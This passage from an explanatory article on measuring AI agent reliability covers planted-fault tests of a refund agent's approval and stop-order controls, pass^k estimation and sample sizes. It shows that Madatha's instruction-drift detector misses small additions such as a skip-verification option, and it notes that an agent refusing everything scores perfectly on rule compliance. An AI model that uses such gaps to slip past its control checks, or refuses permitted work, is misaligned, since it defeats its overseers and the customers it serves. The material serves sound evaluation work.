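The last repair made the program safer but lowered its score, so a team that judged changes by the number of matches would have rejected it. Wang and colleagues found the error because they examined the record of the bracket instead of accepting any answer the code and the label agreed on.

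A separate checking program can help, but it may also contain mistakes. The same researchers used an audit script to inspect 49 changes after an agent had committed them. In 18 of these, the bracket's mounting interface was recorded as not preserved, but the script passed 17 of the 18. It had mistaken the distance to move a hole for the distance from the hole to the edge of the plate.

Independence is also a matter of degree. A later checker reads the holes from the finished design file without using the tool's status field, which removes one shared source of error. But the checker still uses the same geometry library as the program that made the file, so a fault in the library could cause errors in both.

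The shop could have someone who hasn't seen the code write the expected verdicts from the four rules, preferably before the code exists. Soni requires acceptance tests to be written before the feature they cover, which at least prevents a developer from copying the answers from the finished program. When a test and the code disagree, the shop should check the rule before changing either. In another of Wang and colleagues' suites, the score rose from 28 of 40 to 40 of 40 after the team revised the rules, the expected answers and the checking conditions on the same cases. Some of those corrections were surely needed, but a team that can change all three until they match is almost guaranteed a perfect score.

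### What a test total leaves out

Microsoft announced more than 9,500 tests for its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. Without a list of what each test is for, a reader can't estimate m from that number. Thousands of the tests may cover one parser while none cover stop orders. Every test could also pass at Microsoft while a customer runs the toolkit with no policies loaded, in which case it allows actions by default.

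Totals also depend on what the project counts. Wang and colleagues ran 48 cases on five versions of their system, so their 240 results cover only 48 situations. Soni's test suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over six releases, mostly because the runtime gained features. The check of its core invariants still covers the same 291 states and three broken models, so the larger total adds no new kind of evidence about whether an action can bypass the control component.

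A list of obligations is more useful, because it shows which ones have no test. For each obligation, the tester can name a fault that would violate it and a test that has to fail when the fault is present. The shop's list could start like this:

| Rule | Planted fault | Test that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval above $100 | the host looks up approvals by order number alone | approve $101, then submit $102 on the same order |
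| 2. Session limit | the layer ignores earlier refunds | pay $440, then submit $80 |
| 3. Stop order | the host looks for a stop order only at the check | issue a stop between check and payment |
| 4. Errors deny | the layer treats a missing amount as $0 | submit a refund without an amount |

Four rows like these reveal more about the shop's rules than another thousand tests of the first rule would. The list has to come from the written rules, because one compiled from the code would omit any rule the programmer forgot. Wang and colleagues propose that a required check nobody has implemented should count as an unknown and block acceptance. In their experiments, they don't yet compare every published requirement with the checks that ran, and the required diameter of the mounting holes still has no check.

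Madatha (2026) openly acknowledges in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* that a perfect result can mean little. The paper's system manages the configuration files that tell coding agents what they may do. All 237 agent definitions in the study compiled without errors for seven coding tools. The system also caught every planted violation: 10 files altered after it had recorded their checksums, 15 agents that claimed tools above their permission level, and 20 shell commands or file paths from a list of known attack patterns.

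Madatha constructed the 20 commands and paths to match the patterns that the detector looks for, so the tests could hardly have failed. The paper describes the exercise as confirming, among other things, that "a hash check detects a changed hash", and draws no conclusion about how well the system works in practice. The results rule out some basic failures, such as a check that never runs, but the tests don't cover new forms of attack, or a process on the developer's machine that reads the local key and forges the stamp on the file listing what is installed.

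The result can also depend on the size of the planted fault. Madatha's system also checks whether an agent's instructions have drifted from an approved version. It calculates similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the two versions share by the number of distinct words in either, and raises a warning below 0.80. Adding k new words to instructions with n distinct words gives a similarity of n/(n + k), so an attacker could add 25 new words to instructions with 100 distinct words without triggering a warning. Adding a single word, such as an option that skips verification, would leave the similarity at 0.99. A tester who planted only complete rewrites would see the detector catch them all and would not learn that it misses small changes.

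Wang and colleagues decline to turn their result, 0 of 29 hazardous cases accepted, into a probability that the system is safe. They wrote the cases themselves, three or four for each of eight kinds of failure, and nobody knows how often each kind occurs in real engineering work. If the cases had been independent random draws from the hazards that the system will meet, the result would put the acceptance rate below about 10% with 95% confidence.

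Pooling the paper's suites would lower the apparent limit without fixing this problem. Two other suites also ended with no accepted hazards, in 24 and 25 cases, so the pooled result would be 0 out of 78 and the apparent limit would fall below 4%. But in the suite of 24, the layer blocked 15 of the faults with rules that the team had added to cover them.

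## What does pass^k measure, and how is it computed?

Suppose the refund agent, running with a live model, resolves one particular request with probability p, and no trial affects another. Two metrics describe k trials of that request:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one trial succeeds,

pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k trials succeed.

For a benchmark with many tasks, the tester computes the metric for each task and averages the results. At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

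Pass@k comes from code generation, where a model can write ten versions of a function, run unit tests on each and keep one that passes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time and can't issue ten refunds and keep the best one. Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving", because a fairly low k can make anything look good. For example, an agent that succeeds one time in six has a pass@10 of 84%. He still accepts the metric for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person waiting for the result. Pass^k is much stricter. An agent needs a success rate of 98.7% on a task to reach a pass^8 of 90%.

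### A gap that follows from the definitions

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common interface for evaluating agents and argues that pass@k hides how unreliable they are. As evidence, it states that "empirical testing reveals" that an agent might score 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. These figures match the calculated values for p = 0.7 and k = 3, where pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% and pass^3 is 0.7³ = 34.3%.

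They cite a company blog post for this, Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026). The post assumes an agent with a 70% success rate and describes its pass^3 figures as "derived directly from the formula". It also cites Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), which gives the same two percentages for an imaginary agent that rebooks flights. None of the three sources describes an experiment that produced these numbers.

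The arithmetic is correct, but it holds for anything with a 70% success rate, including a biased coin, so it isn't evidence of how unreliable real agents are. The gap would usually be much smaller on a real benchmark with an average success rate of 70%, because the calculation assumes every task is equally hard for the agent.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of trials

In practice the tester doesn't know p. The tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and estimates pass^k for that task with the formula of Yao and colleagues:

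C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The tester needs at least k trials of each task.

Suppose trials A and B succeed, trial C fails, and k is 2. The three trials form three pairs, AB, AC and BC. Only AB consists entirely of successes, so the estimate is 1/3. In general, if c of n trials succeed, then C(c, k) of the C(n, k) possible sets of k trials contain only successes, and the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

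The estimator is unbiased, so if the tester repeated the experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true p^k. Each set of k trials can be scored 1 if all its trials succeed and 0 otherwise. Every set has probability p^k of scoring 1, so its expected score is p^k. The estimate is the average of these scores, so its expected value is also p^k. The sets overlap, but overlap doesn't change the expected value of an average.

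Schmid gives a simpler formula, (c/n)^k, which raises the observed success rate to the power k. It overestimates pass^k on average when k is above 1 and p is strictly between 0 and 1. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that it amounts to drawing k trials with replacement, so it can count the same success more than once. For example, if a task has p = 0.5, the true pass^2 is 25%. With two trials, the simple formula gives 100% after two successes, 25% after one and 0% after none, so its expected value is 37.5%. The unbiased formula gives 100% after two successes and 0% otherwise, so its expected value is 25%.

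### Eight successes in ten trials

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and the tester wants to estimate pass^8. Ten trials contain 45 sets of eight, and only one contains no failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Yet if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

The table below lists every possible result of ten trials for an agent with p = 0.8.

| Successes in 10 trials | Probability of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Simple formula, (c/10)^8 |
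|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average over all results** | | **16.8%** | **28.7%** |

The unbiased estimate is right on average, but it is 2.2% or less in 62% of experiments and 100% in 11% of them. The simple formula is exactly right when there are eight successes, because the observed success rate then equals the true one, but on average across all possible results it is 12 percentage points too high.

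The unbiased estimate varies so much because any two sets of eight trials out of ten have at least six trials in common. The 45 sets therefore contain little more information than one set would. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance,

Σ w_r (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k,

where w_r is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k trials share exactly r trials. Two such sets contain 2k − r different trials between them, so both are all successes with probability p^(2k−r). For ten trials, k = 8 and p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 30 percentage points. More trials help: 80 successes in 100 would give an estimate of 15.6%.

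*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents against simulated users with different personalities, uses the same case to explain pass^k. It describes an agent with "an 80% success rate (8/10 trials)", computes 2.2%, and concludes that there is "only a 2.2% chance" that eight users in a row all have a good experience. This conclusion is too strong, because if the success rate really is 80%, the chance for one repeated task is 17%. A 2.2% chance would require a success rate of about 62%, which ten trials neither rule out nor establish. The formula's 2.2% is one draw from the widely scattered estimates in the table.

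In their own experiments, the estimate is sensitive to the result of a single trial. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times with each of several simulated customers. On a task about refund eligibility, they report pass^8 values between 0.23 and 0.50. With 16 trials, 0.23 corresponds to 14 successes and 0.50 to 15, so one extra success more than doubles the estimate. A 16th success would raise it to 1.00.

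### Why the average success rate does not determine pass^k

Consider three agents on a benchmark of ten tasks, each with an average success rate of 80%.

| Agent's success rate on the ten tasks | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on five tasks, 60% on the other five | 80% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on eight tasks, 0% on the other two | 80% | 80% | 80% |

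For a given average success rate m, pass^k ranges from m^k, when every task has the same success rate, to m, when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never succeeds on the rest. The tester therefore has to apply the formula to each task before averaging. Pooling 80 successes from 100 trials across the ten tasks would give all three agents the same estimate.

If the agent in the last row fails on two recognizable kinds of request, the shop can send those to a person and let the agent handle the others. The agent in the first row might fail on any request, so the shop can't tell in advance which ones to send to a person.

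Pass^8 gives the probability that the next eight customers will all get good service only if they all bring the same request. If each customer instead brings one of the ten requests at random, the chance of serving eight in a row depends only on the agent's average success rate, so it is 0.8^8, or 17%, for all three agents. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion about eight users in a row therefore also assumes that all eight have the same task.

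Tasks in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent using the model Devstral-2 had an average success rate of 63.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 10% and its pass@5 over 99%, but the measured values were 49.1% and 76.2%. An agent using the weaker DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, which would give a pass^5 of 0.5% if all the tasks were equally hard for it, but the measured value was 15.5%. Both agents solved many tasks nearly every time and failed many others nearly every time.

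As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent always solves, and pass@k approaches the share that it can ever solve. A change to the agent can affect one metric and not the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support, and it also rose in the other four areas. But the overall difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. This fits their interpretation that training mainly made success more likely on tasks the model could already sometimes solve.

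### τ-bench and its successors

Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it makes exactly the right change to the database and its messages contain both amounts.

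The best agent at the time used GPT-4o and succeeded in 61.2% of the retail trials and 35.2% of the airline trials. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 61.2% success rate would have meant a pass^8 of 2%, so even this early agent solved some tasks fairly reliably. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models and the tasks have changed.

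systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, an encyclopedia article, traces the later versions. In June 2025, τ²-bench added technical support for phones, where the simulated customer also has tools and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. The maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026, with a banking domain, spoken conversations and corrections to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. Some of the old tasks had expected the agent to break the written policy or to use a payment method that the customer didn't have.

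These corrections raised airline success rates by roughly 14 to 20 percentage points for the models the maintainers retested. If a task's answer key rejects every correct solution, even a perfect agent has a success rate of zero on it, which lowers pass^k for every k. Scores from the original and corrected airline tasks therefore aren't comparable. Princeton HAL is stricter and keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page.

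That page reports consistency separately from accuracy, and its consistency scores can differ greatly from pass^k. One agent has an accuracy of 32.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another has an accuracy of 78.5% and a consistency of 0.50. This is probably because an agent that fails the same tasks every time also counts as consistent. Consistent failure doesn't raise pass^k, which can never exceed the average success rate. In the banking domain of τ³-bench, the best configuration in the original study succeeded in about 25.5% of single trials, so its pass^k can't exceed about 25.5% for any k.

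Recent pass^k scores for named models also come from other task sets. *E-Bench* (2026) tests eleven models on tasks that require the agent to make exact changes to a product's data, with no partial credit. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* gives results for two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Task set | k | Average success | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
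| Kimi-K3 | E-Bench | 3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | E-Bench | 3 | above 66% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 71.7% | 66.4% | 77.0% |

On E-Bench, Kimi-K3's pass@3 and pass^3 differ by 29 points, compared with 63 in Schmid's example, although k is 3 in both and Kimi-K3's average is only slightly above Schmid's 70%. If the tasks had all been equally hard, its pass@3 would have been about 98% and its pass^3 about 40%. The rows can't be used to rank models across task sets, because the tasks and the values of k differ. A pass^3 of 58.8% means that, on average, about four in ten tasks would have at least one failure in three attempts.

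*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ²-bench tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate. This ratio is the probability that, after one success on a randomly chosen task, two more trials of the same task will also succeed. For Kimi-K3 on E-Bench it is about 80%. The ratio separates repeatability from overall ability, but an agent that always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest would score 100%. *SEATauBench* therefore also reports the success rate. It also names the corrected task files, the number of trials and the model that plays the customer, all of which can change the score.

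### What varies from one trial to the next

In τ-bench, every trial of a task starts with the same database and the same hidden instructions for the customer. The tools are deterministic code, so only the messages and actions of the language models playing the customer and the agent vary. Yao and colleagues set the customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1.0 and the agent's to 0.0. The customer might therefore open one trial by asking for a refund and another by complaining about the parcel.

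Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent deterministic. Bjarnason and colleagues found that across ten runs at temperature zero, an agent using DeepSWE-preview solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change a word near the start of a run. The agent then reads the changed text at the next step, and the run can end with a different solution.

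The simulated customer can cause failures too. Systems-analysis.ru describes a review of 100 airline conversations from τ²-bench, 13% of which contained a customer error critical to completing the task. Forgetting a preference could be such an error. Suppose every such error makes the trial fail, and the errors occur independently and with the same probability on every task. A perfect agent would then have a success rate of 87% and a pass^8 of only 33%. Pass^k measures the agent, simulated customer, tools and grader together, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the agent is at fault.

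The tester also decides what counts as the same task. Suppose the refund agent always succeeds with patient customers and succeeds half the time with impatient ones, and half of all customers are impatient. If the tester treats the two kinds of customer as two separate tasks, pass^8 is the average of 100% and 0.4%, or about 50%. If the tester uses one task and picks a new customer at random for each trial, the success rate is 75% and pass^8 is 10%. The agent and the mix of customers are the same in both cases, so a pass^k score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports what stays fixed within a task.

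### When trials share a cause

The formula p^k requires independent trials. Milletarì and Kundu assume that once the success rate of a task is fixed, the result of one trial does not change the probability of success on the next. This assumption fails when a shared cause affects the results of several trials.

Suppose the shop's order database works properly on 80% of days, chosen at random, and the agent succeeds in every trial on those days and in none on the others. A trial on a random day then has an 80% chance of success. Eight trials all succeed with probability 0.8^8, or 17%, if each runs on a different day, but with probability 80% if they all run on the same day, because the database then works for all of them or for none.

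Ten trials on a single day would produce an estimate of either 100% or 0%. Over many such experiments, the estimates average 80%, which is the correct probability that eight trials on the same day all succeed, but not the 17% probability that eight trials on separate days all succeed. A tester who runs all ten trials on a good day sees ten successes and can't detect the bad days by applying any formula to those results.

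Other shared causes are easier to miss. A model provider may update the model behind an unchanged name, so trials before and after the update test two different agents. Trials that run in parallel may all hit the same rate limit. A trial can also affect the next one directly if the tester doesn't reset the database. If the first trial refunds order 1042, a correct agent should refuse to refund it again in the second, and the grader would count that refusal as a failure.

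Fresh databases prevent this last problem, and spreading trials over several days shows some of the variation between days. But if a whole day's trials tend to succeed or fail together, ten more trials on the same day add much less information than one on each of ten new days.

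## How many runs does a reliability claim need?

If the refund agent succeeds in all eight trials of one task, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 100%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that an estimated error of zero doesn't establish a true success rate of 100%. An agent that fails one trial in ten would still pass all eight 43% of the time.

### When no trial has failed

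Let f be the agent's true failure rate. If the trials are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − f)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of f that would make a clean record exactly 5% likely:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the rate above which such a result would have had less than a 5% chance. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

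| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Lower limit on pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 79% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 92% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 99.2% |

So an agent that passes a task in all eight trials could still have a 31% failure rate on that task, and a true pass^8 of only 5%. The pass^8 figure is so low because pass^8 is the probability of passing all eight trials, and eight trials give only one observation of that event.

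The tester has to choose n before testing and count every trial. If one of the 299 trials fails, the results no longer support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials. If the tester changes the prompt after a failure, the result is a new agent, and the count restarts at zero.

Even an agent that fails an average of once in a thousand trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and missing the target. To have a 95% chance of no failures in 299 trials, an agent must fail no more than about once in 5,800 trials on average.

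The trials must also be independent. Some model providers cache their responses to identical inputs, as Bhardwaj (2026) notes in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether a change has made an agent worse. If every later trial reused the cached responses from the first, 299 clean trials would provide only as much evidence as one.

### Very low failure rates

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the shop should expect one failure in a thousand refunds, with a 63% chance of at least one. In a million refunds, it should expect about a thousand. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, one machine would take more than eleven years to run them.

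Aerospace engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common target for life-critical aircraft software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level.

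Butler and Finelli also reject two ways around the problem. One is to use a reliability growth model, which predicts how reliable repaired software will be from its past failures and repairs. They find that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

The other is redundancy. Suppose the shop has a second model check every refund, and each model misses one bad refund in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same bad refund one time in a million. But if the second model misses 5% of the bad refunds the first one missed, perhaps because both misread the same kind of message, the rate is one in 20,000. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure directly, the shop would again need about three million trials. Butler and Finelli argue that, for separately programmed versions of the same software, experiments can't justify assuming independence when the claimed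 failure rates are this low.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini published a calculation that shows how modest. For the refund agent, it works as follows. Suppose that before testing, the shop considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m trials will also be clean is

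(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After a thousand clean trials, the chance of the next thousand also being clean is about 50%, and the chance of the next million being clean is about 0.1%. A clean test therefore supports a forecast about as long as the test. A team with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could start from a more favorable assumption, but much of its confidence would come from those reasons and not from the trials.

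These results concern extreme targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, accepts that methods for quantifying reliability don't suit every piece of software. It argues that where they do, they support risk management, and that without them engineers may miss chances to reduce risk. For the refund agent, 299 trials are feasible, and a failure rate below 1% is worth knowing even though it is far from one in a million.

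### Why 100 tasks run eight times are not 800 observations

So far we have assumed that every trial is an independent draw from the same source. A benchmark usually has a different structure, such as 100 tasks with eight runs each. Even if all 800 runs succeed, this structure doesn't justify putting 800 into the formula and reporting a failure rate below 0.4%.

Suppose the agent always fails on 2% of the kinds of request that customers bring, and never fails on the rest. A random set of 100 tasks has a 13% chance of containing none that the agent fails. In that case all 800 runs succeed, and so would 8,000, because repeating the tasks doesn't test requests outside the set. To allow for this, the tester has to use the number of tasks, n = 100, which gives an upper limit of 3%.

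The same problem affects an ordinary average. Milletarì and Kundu describe a hierarchy in which a scenario (a set of tools and a starting state) contains tasks, and each task has several runs. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

τ²/M + q/(MN).

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rate p across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which measures how much the result of a single run varies on the same task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs per task shrinks only the second.

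Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then τ² is 1/12 and q is 1/6.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 8 runs each | 800 | 3.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 80 runs each | 8,000 | 2.9 points |
| 800 tasks, 1 run each | 800 | 1.8 points |

The 800 runs in the second row estimate the average about as precisely as 240 single runs on different tasks would. The last design gives the most precise average, but it can't measure pass^8 because it runs each task only once.

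Milletarì and Kundu simulate a smaller case with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task. The average success rate is 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points and an approximate 95% interval of 43% to 53%. Accounting for the grouping of runs by task gives a standard error of 7.3 points and an interval of 34% to 63%.

The right error depends on the claim. If the shop cares only about these 20 tasks, the variation between tasks is not a source of error, and enough runs can make the average as precise as the shop likes. If it wants to predict how the agent will do on new requests, it needs the larger error. Even that error assumes that the tasks are a random sample of future requests. If most of the tasks are about lost parcels but most customers ask about damaged goods, more runs won't correct the mismatch.

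A tester can also estimate the error by resampling, without calculating τ² and q. If the test set has 100 tasks, a program draws 100 times from it at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all eight results for each task drawn. It then averages pass^8 over the drawn tasks. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives an approximate 95% interval.

The program has to resample whole tasks rather than individual runs. The agent from the previous section always solved eight of its ten tasks and never solved the other two. With eight runs per task, resampling the 80 runs separately gives its average success rate a standard error of 4.5 points. Resampling whole tasks gives 12.6 points, because another sample of ten tasks could easily have included one or four that the agent never solves.

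Tasks from the same template may share a weakness, so the program should resample whole templates or scenarios. A hundred tasks from ten templates can provide little more evidence than ten tasks. Resampling also fails when every run has succeeded, because every resample then gives 100% and the interval has no width. In that case the tester needs the zero-failure limit, with n set to the number of independent tasks or templates.

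### How far identical runs differ

Teams often run a benchmark once and compare the result with last month's. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such a result can vary even when the setup stays the same. They ran SWE-bench Verified ten times on each of twelve configurations, which combined three models, two scaffolds (host programs) and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs.

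Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% on one scaffold, but a team that ran it only once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation from run to run ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median standard deviation, two runs of the same agent will differ by three points or more about 16% of the time.

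Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete benchmark runs each agent needs for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Real difference | Runs per agent at the median spread | Runs per agent at the largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 2 points | 9 | 13 |
| 1 point | 36 | 51 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. Their own ten runs per agent were enough to detect differences of about two points.

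The spread between these runs comes only from execution, since the 500 tasks were the same each time. For the Devstral-2 agent from the previous section, which averaged 63.5%, that spread was 1.1 points. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of programming work, the hierarchical formula would add a standard error of roughly 1.9 points for the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs would cut the execution error to about 0.35 points but leave the error from task choice unchanged. The recommended numbers of runs are therefore enough to compare two agents on this benchmark, but not to predict how an agent will do on other work.

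### Comparing two versions task by task

When both versions of an agent attempt the same tasks, the tester can compare their results task by task, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) does this with OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One of the agents tested, Agent S3 with GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks and in all ten runs on about 36%.

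Their first paired test, McNemar's test, labels a task "consistently solved" if every run succeeds. Let b be the number of tasks that are consistently solved only after the change, and c the number that are consistently solved only before it. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose the shop changes its refund agent's prompt, and 12 tasks become consistent while 3 become inconsistent. The statistic is 81/15 = 5.4, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the change had no effect. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few tasks, gives 3.5%. If 30 tasks improved and 21 got worse, the net gain would still be nine tasks, but the statistic would be only 1.6, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

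Some tasks will switch labels even if the agent stays the same. With three runs per version, a task with a 90% success rate gets different labels in the two versions about 40% of the time. These switches are equally likely in either direction, so the test measures only the imbalance between the two directions.

McNemar's test does not count partial progress, so a task that goes from one success in eight to seven in eight is treated as unchanged. The second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares the number of successes on each task. It ranks the changes by size and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines.

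Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used both tests to find out what makes these agents unreliable, with three runs per task in each setting. When they rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, a net gain of 48 consistently solved tasks. Kimi 2.5 had a net gain of only nine, which was not significant under McNemar's test, but the rise in its success counts was significant under the Wilcoxon test. Cosmetic changes to the desktop caused a net loss of 20 consistently solved tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

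Removing the randomness in how the models choose words had mixed effects. One small model, OpenCUA, gained a net 20 consistently solved tasks, while another, from the Qwen family, lost 20. A team that sets the temperature to zero hoping for a steadier agent should therefore test that change like any other.

### A release decision that can be inconclusive

The shop still has to decide whether to release the new version. Bhardwaj's framework allows three verdicts. The tester chooses a required success rate θ and computes a 95% confidence interval for the true rate from the trials. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above θ, "fail" if the whole interval is below θ, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

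Suppose the shop requires a success rate of 85% on routine requests and draws a different request for each trial. The table uses the numbers from an example in the paper.

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | inconclusive | keep the old version |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | inconclusive | keep the old version |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass | release |

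Every row has the same observed success rate, 90%, but a different number of trials. The agent only just passes, since 179 successes would have been inconclusive. A simpler rule that released any version with at least 85% successes in 50 trials would have accepted this agent at once, but it would accept an agent with a true success rate of 80% about 19% of the time.

The shop should commit to 200 trials before it starts. If it computes the interval after 50, 100 and 200 trials and stops at the first pass, an agent slightly below 85% gets three chances to pass by luck, and the interval's 95% confidence level no longer holds. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so 200 trials could cost $1,000 to $3,000.

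### Stopping early, and what it saves

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets a tester check the results after every trial without losing control of the error rates. It compares two hypotheses, such as a 90% success rate and an 80% one. Bhardwaj allows a 5% chance of failing an agent at 90% and a 10% chance of passing one at 80%.

The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. The agent can therefore pass after 20 successes in a row, or after 26 trials if one of them fails. It fails if the first five trials all fail. The paper's formulas give an average of about 54 trials whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%, but its worked example gives 52 and 34, respectively.

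A pass after 20 clean trials means only that such a run is about ten times as likely at a 90% success rate as at 80%. It doesn't establish a success rate of 90%, because the zero-failure limit still allows a failure rate of 14%. A team that worries more about releasing a bad agent than about delaying a good one should reduce the test's 10% error rate, which will require more trials.

Bhardwaj reports that sequential stopping cut the number of trials by 78%, from 100 to 22. The experiment covered four models and three kinds of work (online shopping, customer support and programming), with 25 repetitions of each combination tested. The number of trials was 22 every time because every trial succeeded. Any failure would have made the test longer, so the 78% saving is the best case for an agent that passes.

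The experiment also included no planted faults, so it doesn't show how often the shorter test would catch an agent that had become worse. Bhardwaj summarizes each run as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as its length, cost and tool use, and reports that comparing fingerprints detected behavioral changes with 86% power. But the success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so none of those changes made the agent fail a task. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation when the paper appeared.

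The paper's largest claimed saving is 100%, which comes from analyzing stored records of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. This can work for some checks, such as whether past runs broke a rule, but the shop can't use it to decide whether to release a new version, because a new version has no earlier runs. Under one of the paper's own theorems, the candidate has to be run, although stored runs can serve as the baseline.

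## Does a high pass^k score show that an agent is safe?

A high pass^k score shows that an agent is safe only if the rule for a pass includes safe behavior, and then only for harms that the grader can detect. Pass^k is the probability that k runs all pass, so its meaning depends on what counts as a pass.

Suppose the shop also requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before it opens an order. A customer asks for a $140 refund on order 1042, and the tester runs this request ten times. In six runs, the agent verifies the customer and waits for a supervisor's approval, and the customer gets the refund. In three runs, the customer gets the refund with approval, but the agent opens the order without verifying the customer. In the last run, the agent verifies the customer but wrongly says the order isn't eligible for a refund.

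| Rule for a pass | Passes in 10 runs | Estimate of pass^4 | Pass^4 of an agent that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| the customer gets the refund | 9 | 60% | 0% |
| the agent breaks no rule | 7 | 17% | 100% |
| both | 6 | 7% | 0% |

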